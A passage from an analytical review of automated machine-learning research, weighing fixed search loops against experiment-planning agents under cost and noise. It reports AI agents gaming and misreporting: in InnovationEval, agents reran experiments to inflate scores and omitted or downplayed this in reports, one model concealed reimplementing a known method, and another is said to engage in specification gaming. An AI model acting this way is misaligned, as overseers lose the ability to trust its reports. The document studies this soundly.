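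The average idea improved, but the best idea in each batch did not. In post-training, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still well below the baseline's 48.0%. In pre-training, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the baseline's reward was 0.307.

Even the rise in the average reward may reflect fewer crashes rather than better ideas. If every successful pre-training run earned about 0.30, the first average would imply that 65% of the ideas ran successfully and the last that 82% did, which would account for the entire increase. The paper also reports the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers are 1 divided by the average rewards, so they include the failures too.

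The model had learned to propose safe ideas. Versions of two simple changes, replacing one kind of normalisation with another and averaging the parameters of several checkpoints, made up 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model also reasoned for less and less time before proposing an idea, apparently because long reasoning led to complicated ideas that were more likely to crash.

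Training that maximises average reward favours an idea that always runs and scores 0.31 over one that scores 0.33 half the time and crashes otherwise. The second idea is much more useful to a search, which keeps only the best result and loses little when a candidate fails. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped these attempts early because none clearly helped in the first few batches. Rewarding the best idea in a batch would suit the search better, but it would also reward lucky scores.

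### Would the winners work elsewhere?

The post-training scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest accuracy measured during its run. If researchers measure a run ten times after its accuracy has levelled off, with an independent error of about one point each time, the highest measurement will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The search then selects the best of 500 such scores, which biases the winning score further upward. These effects could easily account for the lead over the best student, but not for the 21-point improvement over the baseline, whose score is also the highest from its run.

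Program search still needs to be tested on problems that played no part in selecting the programs. Bespoke Labs designed AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine learning tasks, around this distinction. Agents can see their validation scores during 24 hours of work, but the benchmark measures how quickly they improve on a private test set.

Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their winners work on larger models or other datasets. They describe the simplified version of GRPO as better only in their set-up. That restriction is sensible because the steps the simplified version removes mainly keep training stable, and a longer run or a larger model might need them. Autoresearch provides better evidence on whether gains carry over to larger models, because Karpathy doubled the number of layers and ran the new recipe several times.

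Such a check would cost about $1,000, a fifth of the price of one search, for three runs each of the baseline and the winning pre-training recipe. This uses the earlier estimate of $167 per run of a billion-parameter model. The check would show whether the winner transfers, but not whether the search had discarded a better recipe.

Scale is likely to matter even more when language models design whole architectures. Si and colleagues cite *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) as an example of language models proposing new architectures and implementing them for testing. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that tests on small models are more reliable in a search for refinements than in a search for a successor to the transformer.

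### Contributions to a record that is hard to beat

The NanoGPT speedrun is a test against a strong baseline, because each entry has to beat everything people have found so far. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI system together with a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. It added that many recent human records are similar, so four cases can't show that AI systems' ideas are less original than people's.

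Two of the four changes made kernels faster. One merged several operations in the loss calculation, and the other improved how a kernel reads memory. Neither needs a full training run to score. The remaining two changes altered how the model learns, for instance by starting on shorter sequences of text. Station, the system behind that record, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

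None of the four teams disclosed how much computing its system used or how many of its attempts failed, and METR could not tell how closely people had directed the work. The records show that AI systems can find improvements even in heavily optimised training code, but not how much computing or human effort an improvement takes.

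## Do agents that plan their own experiments use a limited budget better?

A laboratory limited to 20 training runs has to choose them carefully. An agent that plans its own experiments can decide after each result what to run next. The Stanford search instead gave every idea one run with the same time limit, however promising or doubtful its score.

### What a run is worth

A run is useful only if its result could change what the laboratory does next. The expected benefit of that change is called the value of information. Suppose a laboratory will adopt at most one new idea and has budget for one more run. Idea A has been run once and improved the score by 1.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Idea B has not been run. The laboratory can run A again with a new seed or try B.

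Suppose also that the true effects of the laboratory's ideas average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. After n runs whose measured effects add up to S, the best estimate of an idea's effect is then

S / (n + 1)

so the estimate for A is 0.75σ. If adopting an idea costs nothing, a second run of A changes the decision only if it comes out below −1.5σ, which has about a 3% chance of happening. B would replace A if its first result were above 1.5σ, which has a 14% chance. The value of a run is

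s [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where s is the standard deviation of the change that the run will make to the estimate (0.41σ for A and 0.71σ for B), z is how far the estimate must move to change the decision, divided by s, and φ and Φ are the normal density and distribution functions.

Now suppose that adopting either idea requires further work, which is worthwhile only if the effect is larger than 0.7σ. A's estimated effect is barely above that limit, and there is a 45% chance that a second result would be below 0.6σ, which would bring the estimate under the limit.

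| Situation | Value of another seed for A | Value of a first run of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption costs nothing | 0.005σ | 0.052σ |
| Adoption is worthwhile only above 0.7σ | 0.139σ | 0.052σ |

Trying B is worth ten times as much in the first situation, but repeating A is worth almost three times as much in the second. The evidence about A is the same in both, so a rule like "always repeat a good result" would waste runs.

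A programmer could build this calculation into a fixed search loop, given estimates of the noise and of how much ideas vary. Other decisions are harder to write as rules. If the loss suddenly jumps halfway through a run, the learning rate may be too high, and it makes sense to retry the idea at a lower rate. A loop that records only the final score would count the idea as a failure.

Isolating a cause also takes fewer runs if each test is chosen using the result of the last. Suppose one of 16 changes is making a model worse. Removing them one at a time can take 15 runs, but removing half of the remaining candidates each time takes four. This assumes that the changes don't interact and that the damage is much larger than the noise.

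Such tests have to run in sequence, which makes them slow. The Stanford pre-training search finished 800 runs in just over four hours because it trained 80 ideas at once. An agent that waited for each 25-minute result before choosing the next run would need two weeks for the same number. Planning therefore saves time only if it greatly reduces the number of runs.

### Direct comparisons with fixed loops

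*CVEvolve* compares a flexible agent with two fixed loops on one task, measuring how far a small, noisy X-ray image had shifted relative to another. The researchers made 809 pairs of images with known shifts and held out a tenth of them from the search. The agent worked for 20 rounds, and in each round it could look at the images, write and run code, search the literature and revise its algorithm before submitting it. Of the fixed loops, OpenEvolve ran for 500 iterations and ERA, which uses tree search, ran for 300.

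On the holdout set, CVEvolve's best algorithm had an average error of 0.12 pixels, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve's and 0.50 for ERA's. A simple brute-force method had an error of 0.98. OpenEvolve and ERA had both stopped improving by the end, so more iterations probably wouldn't have closed the gap with CVEvolve.

The comparison provides little evidence about efficiency, because one CVEvolve round can include many tests. It also appears to rest on one search per method, a practice Oved and colleagues found unreliable. Even if the advantage is real, it may come from viewing images or searching the literature rather than from planning. CVEvolve is partly a fixed loop itself, since a separate program decides whether the next round should invent, tune or combine algorithms. That program follows the agent's suggestions only when those attached to recent strong candidates match.

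Another task in the paper is closer to machine learning research because the algorithm had to include a neural network, with up to 60 minutes for each training run. The error on the development data stopped falling after round 4, and the search ended at round 14 instead of the planned 20. The holdout set had only five image pairs, so its scores were very noisy. The researchers made the judgement about noise themselves, choosing a candidate that did well on both sets over the one with the lowest holdout error. The paper gives no result for a fixed loop on this task.

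Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested planning more thoroughly and got a different answer. The system asks a language model to follow the scientific method while writing algorithms that find short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Before each test, the agent writes a hypothesis and predicts the score. Afterwards, it has to explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem.

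The resulting algorithm scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A standard tool called STREME scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long. Smith then removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered. Smith ran each version ten times, and the table gives the average best score after 15 scored attempts. For comparison, Smith also estimated the best score from 15 independent attempts by the same model, without feedback between attempts.

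| Version | Best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Full method without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full method without explaining wrong predictions | 0.854 |
| None of the method, but with detailed feedback | 0.846 |
| 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt that includes the last attempt | 0.890 |

The full method did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. In the versions that required predictions, the score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the agents did not get better at predicting during a run. Wang, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that past results help a language model rank untested changes. They used a much stronger model, and ranking a given list may be easier than predicting the score of code the model has not yet written.

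The minimal prompt's lead disappeared on more realistic data. The 15 attempts had used synthetic datasets, so Smith re-scored the programs on 53 real ones. The best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full method and 0.876 for independent attempts. OpenEvolve reached 0.862, and a variant of CodeEvolve, another open-source program search, reached 0.882. Each figure is the highest of several programs on the same 53 datasets, so the winner's curse affects them all and the small differences between them mean little. In one run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the score on synthetic data kept improving.

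Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already knows. This is a broad conclusion from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. Smith had expected that removing parts of the method would not help, so the finding that it did is exploratory. Even the minimal version was an agent that could test its code and search the web before submitting an attempt, so the results are stronger evidence against making a model fill in forms than against letting it choose its experiments.

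Smith, not the agent, made some of the project's most important planning decisions. After 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement, Smith paused the original search and found two faults. The synthetic benchmark predicted real performance poorly, and the software was deleting diagnostic reports before the agent could read them. A better rule for choosing the next candidate would not have fixed either problem.

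In both the DNA and the X-ray shift comparisons, scoring an attempt took very little compute. Smith's entire original search ran on a machine with two processor cores. Simple methods have an advantage in such cases, because another attempt may cost less than thinking carefully about which one to make. At the prices Smith gives, the extra tokens for the full method cost very roughly $10 per scored attempt. That would be a large addition to a $3 training run but a small one to the $167 run of a billion-parameter model.

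Foster and colleagues' searches trained models, which brings them closer to the conditions in which planning should help, but the gain from pilot runs was barely statistically significant. A fairer test would run the same language model in a fixed loop and as a planning agent, with the same number of training runs for each, then retrain the winners with new seeds. Ten searches of each kind, with 100 runs per search at $3 a run, would cost about $6,000 plus the cost of the language model. They could reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 times the standard deviation between searches.

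### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one that people recently published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

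Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's best result was 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently achieved by copying earlier methods it had access to. But Sol's method slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%.

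Both agents reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from the random differences between them. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own reruns out of its report. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, but they can't rule out confusion.

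Rerunning a promising method is often sensible, as the example of idea A shows, but the agent has to let the second result lower its estimate as well as raise it. If it keeps only the better score, a repeat can't expose a bad method. Retraining each final submission with new seeds, as OpenAI's organisers did for record entries in Parameter Golf, would remove most of the benefit of keeping only the better score.

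Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra partially reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any model. It didn't mention the method in its own report, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the published result, so coming up with the right idea isn't the only difficulty.

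Fable 5.1's decision to give up looks like a planning mistake. Suppose that half of all first implementations contain an error that hides a good method's benefit. If an agent is 95% sure that a published method works, three independent failures should lower its confidence only to about 70%. The next run should test the implementation, perhaps on a smaller problem with a known answer, before the agent abandons the idea. If the agent had instead been 50% sure of a new idea, the same three failures would leave only an 11% chance that it works, and moving on would be reasonable.

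InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, a published success. The comparison leaves out researchers who tried other ideas and failed, and an ordinary research team might also fail to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. The results also can't show whether a fixed loop would have done better with the same budget. Owen and Bye add that current models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

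### Research questions without an automatic score

SDPO's gain gives an agent a number to try to match, but much of research has no such target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced "shadow evaluations". The study took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as a conference submission.

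Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, GPU credits and web access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help and proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original researchers. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and wrote that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

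Many of the failures were in how the agents used their budgets. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the draft again. The agent gained nothing from unspent money, so any experiment with even a small chance of improving the paper would have been worth running.

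The agents also dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had selected by hand or generated. A negative result from such a test may be almost no evidence against a hypothesis. If a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a test detects a real effect only 20% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, a negative result lowers that chance to 46%. If the test detected a real effect 80% of the time instead, a negative result would lower it to 17%. The agents treated the results of weak tests as substantive findings. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

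Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get regular reviews from AI systems. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on one such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, by itself. It states that compute is not the bottleneck for the systems it tested.

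Two thirds of the co-authors surveyed beforehand thought that the scaffold, the software around the model, might explain a failure, so the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This run had nearly all the same problems, except that it spent its budget too quickly. It used the full $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing more in the roughly 100 hours left. The team also asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from a pilot, but Fable 5 put too much weight on a single sample and did not fix the underlying failures.

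The results warrant caution because the study covers only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI system had written them, and both reviewers are co-authors of the study. Its core team is also publicly associated with the view that AI systems will not soon automate their own development. Every agent had to submit a paper, even if it had found nothing worth publishing. The team couldn't fully test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its use for advanced AI research, and those limits may also have hurt the model's performance in InnovationEval.

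Peer review is a noisy way to evaluate papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Scores of 1 and 2 from experts who had studied the same questions for months are less ambiguous than ordinary rejections, but each review took days of expert time, so no search could use such scores thousands of times.

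The co-authors also disagree about the cause. Two of them write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some colleagues think the agents lack creativity, while others think they become locked into early conclusions. A new scaffold might correct the second problem, for example by starting a fresh agent that has not seen the earlier conclusions, but it would be less likely to correct the first.

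### How cheap were the scores when agents succeeded?

Planning agents have done much better when a computer can score the result. In one example from alignment research, Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents worked in parallel to improve weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's judgements. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues describe the reported result as an improvement over a limited human comparison.

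The score was the trained model's performance on a later test, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's research was original or well argued. Each score required some training, but weak-to-strong experiments usually fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning even a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens costs about $6 by the earlier estimate, so an agent could afford hundreds of attempts and repeat the best ones. The scores would still vary with the random seed, and a method that does well on the chosen tests might not help people supervise a more capable system.

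Runs are even cheaper in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test of three models that started from a record of 1.98 seconds on one GPU. Fable 5 beat the record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. At $2 an hour, a 1.98-second run costs about a tenth of a cent, roughly as much as a FunSearch candidate, and an agent can repeat a doubtful result a thousand times in a little over half an hour. But according to the title, Fable also engaged in "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, so cheap repetition did not make the score safe to optimise.

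Other successes are harder to assess. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical account of its models, does not mention this contribution. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research favour successes, so it is hard to generalise from them.

The agents in InnovationEval had an automatic score as a clear target, but they still spent some of their budget on reruns that could only make their results look better. These reruns could raise their scores, so the noise must have been large enough to look like progress. Their 3,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for more than five million runs of the CIFAR-10 code but far fewer experiments in post-training a language model, so they needed to get more information from each run.

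## Do cost and noise make experiment-planning agents necessary?

The experiments so far don't settle whether agents that plan their own research use a small budget better than fixed loops do. One could still argue that automated research will have to move to such agents, because nothing else can cope with a few noisy results. The argument has four steps:

1. Program search needs a large number of reliable scores.
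2. Important ideas in machine learning can't supply them, because each score takes a training run, varies with the random seed and may not hold for larger models.
3. With only a few noisy runs, progress depends on choosing experiments well and interpreting them correctly.
4. Only a system that plans over a long project can do that.

### Which steps hold?

Program search needs many scores, but the number depends on the quality of the proposals and the size of the gains. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer scores than FunSearch did, and 800 were enough for the Stanford search because its baseline was weak.

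An automated search can't get enough scores for some important ideas, such as a new reinforcement learning method for a very large model. It can get enough for faster kernels, and the problem is only partial for training data and optimizers, which researchers can often compare on small models. So the argument that cost and noise make experiment-planning agents necessary, even if sound, would apply to only part of the field.

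Choosing and interpreting runs well matters more when a search can afford only 20 of them instead of a million. But people can write rules for many of these choices into a fixed loop in advance, such as when to repeat a close result. It is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

The last step is the weakest. It holds only if the planner has to be a machine, but people already do research with a few expensive, noisy runs. It also depends on what "agent" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

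### Three meanings of "agent"

Under one definition, an agent is any system that chooses its next experiment from past results. A simple fixed loop can meet this definition. One example is the racing method in *AdaEva*, which keeps testing candidates until a statistical test separates them.

"Agent" can also mean a system that carries out a bounded task in many steps, such as a coding agent that turns an idea into a working program, runs it, fixes the errors and reports the score.

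Finally, an agent can be a system that pursues a goal across a whole project lasting days or months. It decides which questions to work on, keeps track of what it has learned and changes its approach when one fails. Kirgis and colleagues required this of their agents, which had to produce a conference paper from a research question.

Cost and noise are clearly good reasons to choose experiments based on past results, since a run that can't change any decision wastes money. They are a much weaker reason to carry out tasks in many steps, because somebody would have to write and debug the code even if training were free and its results exact. Still, checking the code first is more worthwhile when a run is expensive.

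The need for a project-level goal is harder to judge. Someone has to choose the question in any research, even when each evaluation costs little. But a bad choice of direction does more damage when runs are few, because a laboratory with 20 runs can explore perhaps two directions, while one with a million can explore a hundred at once.

### The case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern compares "tool AIs", which only give people information to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. Gwern argues that agents will displace tools because they are more valuable to their users and because they learn better, since a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computing time doesn't waste them on things it has already learned.

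The statistical evidence for this is good. Gwern points out that checking a trial's results as they arrive can often let it stop after a fraction of the usual sample, and that adapting a design to early results can bring gains of 50% or more over dividing the sample evenly. In some toy problems the advantage is much larger. Suppose a system has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, and can test whether any given point is above it. It needs roughly a thousand tests if it picks points at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range.

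Noise reduces the advantage of adaptive choice in machine learning. Suppose a laboratory searches for the best learning rate by repeatedly halving the range. Near the optimum, the difference in loss between two settings typically shrinks with the square of their distance from it. Each halving therefore cuts the difference to a quarter, and detecting it through the noise takes 16 times as many runs as in the round before. Adaptive choice still helps, but mostly in the first few rounds.

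Most of Gwern's examples also concern the choice of data or computation. They include attention, which selects the relevant parts of an input, and algorithms that decide which of several options to test next. None of these requires pursuing a goal for months. The examples are strong evidence that a research system should choose its experiments adaptively, but weak evidence that it should run the whole project.

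Gwern also makes a more general argument. An agent can always choose not to act and so work as a tool, which means the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time left for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. With 20 noisy runs, an agent may well have neither. Gwern concedes that agents can need much more computation to train and can learn either more or less from the same amount of data. The advantage Gwern claims is for the long run, so it is of little help to a laboratory whose budget is about to run out.

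### Choosing experiments by expected information

Statisticians have a method for choosing experiments that requires no lasting goal. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe how it works. The researcher first assigns a probability to each possible explanation, then states how likely each result of each experiment would be if that explanation were true. From these numbers, the method calculates how much each experiment would reduce the researcher's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

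H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of an experiment is

H(before) − average H(after)

where the average covers all the results the experiment might have. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) calls this the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences.

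Suppose a new optimizer has lost to the old one. The laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that the idea is bad, a 25% chance that the learning rate was too high and a 25% chance that the code has a bug. If a run corrects the real fault, the new optimizer wins 80% of the time. Otherwise it wins 5% of the time, by luck.

| Next run | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Same recipe with a new seed | 0 bits |
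| Lower learning rate | 0.40 bits |
| Rewritten code | 0.40 bits |
| Lower learning rate and rewritten code | 0.48 bits |

Running a new seed is useless because its result is equally likely under all three explanations. Changing the learning rate and the code together is best because it divides the possibilities most evenly. If the optimizer then wins, the chance that the idea is bad falls to 6%, and the next run can test which change mattered. If it loses, that chance rises to 83%.

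Noise reduces the information a run provides. If the corrected optimizer won only 30% of the time and a bad one won 20% of the time, the combined run would provide about 0.01 bits instead of 0.48. To account for cost, a laboratory can compare runs by information per dollar. By that measure, a $3 run that provides 0.1 bits is a much better buy than a $167 run that provides 0.48.

The calculation's only output is a recommended experiment, and it doesn't favour either optimizer. A person can run the experiment, enter the result and calculate again, so experiments can be chosen adaptively without an agent that pursues a project.

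One objection is that good research requires looking further ahead. *PASOA* (2024) describes the usual version of the method as "greedy or myopic", because it chooses each experiment as if it were the last. But other versions look ahead. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes training a neural network to choose experiments so that the whole sequence provides as much information as possible. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) treats the plan as a rule that takes all the results so far and returns the next experiment. Such a rule can plan over many steps, but people specify the question and the set of experiments.

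A more serious objection is that the most informative experiment isn't always the most useful. In the earlier choice between repeating idea A and trying idea B, a first run of B provides 0.50 bits about B's effect, while a second run of A provides only 0.29 bits about A's. Yet repeating A was worth more when only a large effect would justify adopting an idea. Rainforth and colleagues note that the method also works with other measures of usefulness, so a laboratory could use the value of the decision instead, but someone would then have to specify what the results are for.

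### What open research may lack

Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its model of how experiments turn out, and that rules of thumb can be better when no accurate model can be built. The method can also require a lot of computation. Halving the error of the standard estimate of expected information takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Newer techniques remove this difference, and the calculation is easy when an experiment has only a few possible results, as in the optimizer example.

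*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes estimates of expected information as often biased and noisy. A laboratory that always runs the experiment with the highest estimate therefore faces a form of the winner's curse, because some experiments will look informative without being so.

The biggest difficulty for machine learning research is listing the possible explanations for a result. Suppose that the new optimizer is good and the learning rate and code are fine, but the evaluation script is reading the wrong file. The laboratory makes both changes and runs the experiment twice, and the optimizer loses both times. The laboratory's confidence that the idea is bad rises from 50% to 96%, because the faulty script was not on its list of explanations. It can't detect the mistake from the results, since a bad idea would also be expected to lose. The software that deleted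 diagnostic reports in Smith's project was a hidden fault of this kind.

Language models might supply some of what is missing, since they can suggest explanations and the best ones can already predict the results of small training runs fairly well. A laboratory could use these explanations and predictions in the calculation. But it would still need a person or a system to question the list of explanations when the experiments seem to be working normally, which is closer to what people mean by research judgement.

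### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system to fill this gap without becoming an agent. One component of their "Scientist AI" generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They chose this design mainly for safety. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, an ability to act on the world, and goals, so they aim to build a system with intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals.

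In the researchers' version of the research cycle, the system keeps many competing theories, each with a probability. A second neural network proposes experiments, and the more an experiment would help distinguish the theories, the more often the network proposes it. To keep costs down, the researchers would train this network on made-up results. The system picks a candidate experiment and a theory, generates a result that the theory makes likely, and learns from many such cases how informative each experiment would be. People then carry out or simulate the proposed experiments, and the new data go back into the cycle.

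This shows how a system could help plan research without aiming for any particular outcome. But it is a research plan, so it has no results to compare with an agent's. It also depends on the system's ability to generate the right theory, which the standard method lacks.

Machine learning is a hard case for the proposal because its experiments are programs. Biology experiments need someone to carry them out in a laboratory, but a short script could send each proposed machine learning experiment to a GPU and return the result. Bengio and colleagues design their system to have no memory between questions, and they acknowledge that feeding its answers and new observations into the next question could turn it into an agent. A script that did this would speed up the research, so people would remain in the cycle only because the laboratory chose to keep them there.

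A loop that uses results to choose the next experiment isn't necessarily dangerous. Successive halving does this too, but it only chooses among the candidates on its list. The risk that Bengio and colleagues describe comes from combining the loop with broad intelligence and a lasting goal. They also want to exclude experiments in which the system would interfere with its own sources of information. The difference between a tool and an agent is therefore a matter of degree, and a laboratory could move from one to the other gradually.

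### Dividing research among services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that automated research doesn't need a general agent at any point, and that agents are "useful products, not necessary components" of the process. AI development already consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. A separate system could provide each of these as a service, with a limited task, budget and deadline. Together, the services could improve AI technology, including themselves, with less and less human effort.

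Much of the automation in machine learning looks like this. AlphaEvolve rewrites a kernel, a language model predicts which idea will do better, and a scaling law estimates the loss of a larger model. None of these tasks requires information about why the laboratory wants the result. Memory doesn't require an agent either. Wang, Liu and colleagues improved a language model's rankings by putting past experiments in its prompt, and every service in a laboratory could read the same records.

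Expensive, noisy tests make it harder to keep the services separate. When a run fails, the cause may be the idea, the code, the settings or the benchmark, and each may have come from a different service. If every service assumes that the others did their jobs, the laboratory will abandon good ideas. The laboratory could test each part separately if runs were cheap, but with only 20 runs, it needs someone who understands how the parts fit together and can decide which to suspect.

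Drexler's model has room for this role because it includes systems that manage research by allocating resources to productive activities, guided by feedback from people. But a system that allocates the whole budget, remembers why earlier projects failed and decides what to try next has most of the abilities of an experiment-planning agent. The remaining difference is whether people or the system decides what counts as success and when the work ends.

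### People plan and tools search

One compromise is for people to set the plan and tools to run the searches, as in most of the successes so far. For example, people rewrote the cap set problem partway through the FunSearch project, and Karpathy chose the metric and the length of each run for autoresearch.

The usual objection to having people plan experiments is that they are too slow. Gwern makes this point with Amdahl's law: if a person accounts for half the time in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. But if someone needs an hour after each long training run to read the results and choose the next run, the same calculation shows that replacing them would give a much smaller speedup.

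| Length of each run | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes (autoresearch) | 13 times |
| 25 minutes (the Stanford pre-training search) | 3.4 times |
| 1.55 hours (124 million parameters on one GPU) | 1.6 times |
| 17 days (70 billion parameters on 1,000 GPUs) | 1.002 times |

Even if the person took a full day to decide, removing them from the 17-day cycle would make it only 6% faster. An hour of a researcher's time costs far less than an $820,000 training run. So expensive tests make good planning more valuable, but they also make it easier to justify paying people to do it. This is an important weakness in the argument for agents, which rests on the assumption that the planner has to be automated.

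The table covers only one sequence of runs. A laboratory running thousands of small experiments at once might have too few researchers to read every result carefully. People would then be a bottleneck even if each run took days, and an agent could inspect each run while it was still training.

Drexler suggests dividing human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. A person who has to approve every run is participating, and may delay the work. Setting objectives and assessing results is guidance, and watching for problems is monitoring; neither has to delay the next experiment. In machine learning, people might choose the question and the final test while an agent spends a fixed budget on small runs. The agent would need to plan a few days of work, but it wouldn't need to control the whole project.

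### What is necessary and what competition rewards

Agents aren't necessary for better machine learning research, because people can plan the experiments. Research with no people in it would need some automated system to do the planning, whatever the cost and noise of the tests. Cost and noise mainly determine how good the planning has to be.

Laboratories may still adopt agents they don't strictly need. An agent can work overnight, and copies of it can work on many projects at once. A laboratory short of researchers might accept somewhat worse planning in return for much more of it. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems, and Gwern expects this pressure to remain even where regulation or fear of accidents slows adoption.

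Drexler disagrees about how far this pressure extends. He accepts that competition will favour taking people out of fast technical loops, but argues that it needn't make people give up strategic decisions, because they can get advice from a system without handing it control. This seems most plausible for rare, expensive decisions, such as choosing a 17-day run, and less plausible for the thousands of small decisions that lead up to one, which can determine the options people see.

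Agents give a laboratory a competitive advantage only if it can rely on their results. In InnovationEval, two agents did not fully report reruns that had inflated their scores. A laboratory that can't trust an agent's report has to repeat the agent's main experiments, and if the runs are expensive, this could use up much of what the agent saved.

### Cost and noise limit agents too

Gwern's most striking examples of agents overtaking people come from games. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs, and at first they chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, they were losing many games through their own mistakes. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

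Those programs could play an enormous number of games, and each game had an exact result. A system that learned to plan research in the same way would need the results of whole projects, which are noisy and far more expensive than single training runs. If two versions of an agent differ by half the standard deviation between projects, a reliable comparison takes about 63 projects with each. At InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours per project, finding out which of the two is better would cost about $760,000.

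It is also hard to tell which decisions made a project succeed. If each project involves 20 independent decisions that matter equally, and its final score has no noise, then each decision accounts for a twentieth of the variation in scores. It would take about 150 such projects to show reliably that one kind of decision helps.

Agents built on language models don't have to learn planning from scratch, because their training data describe how people have done research. Human researchers also learn to plan from far fewer than 150 projects, partly by studying why individual experiments failed. Developers could give agents similar feedback on each decision, or train them on projects with very small models. But training on small projects can teach the wrong habits. When Si and colleagues trained a model on the scores of its ideas, it learned to propose safe ideas that rarely crashed. An agent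 trained on five-minute runs might likewise learn to abandon anything that starts slowly, and its developers would have to test it on much longer projects to notice.
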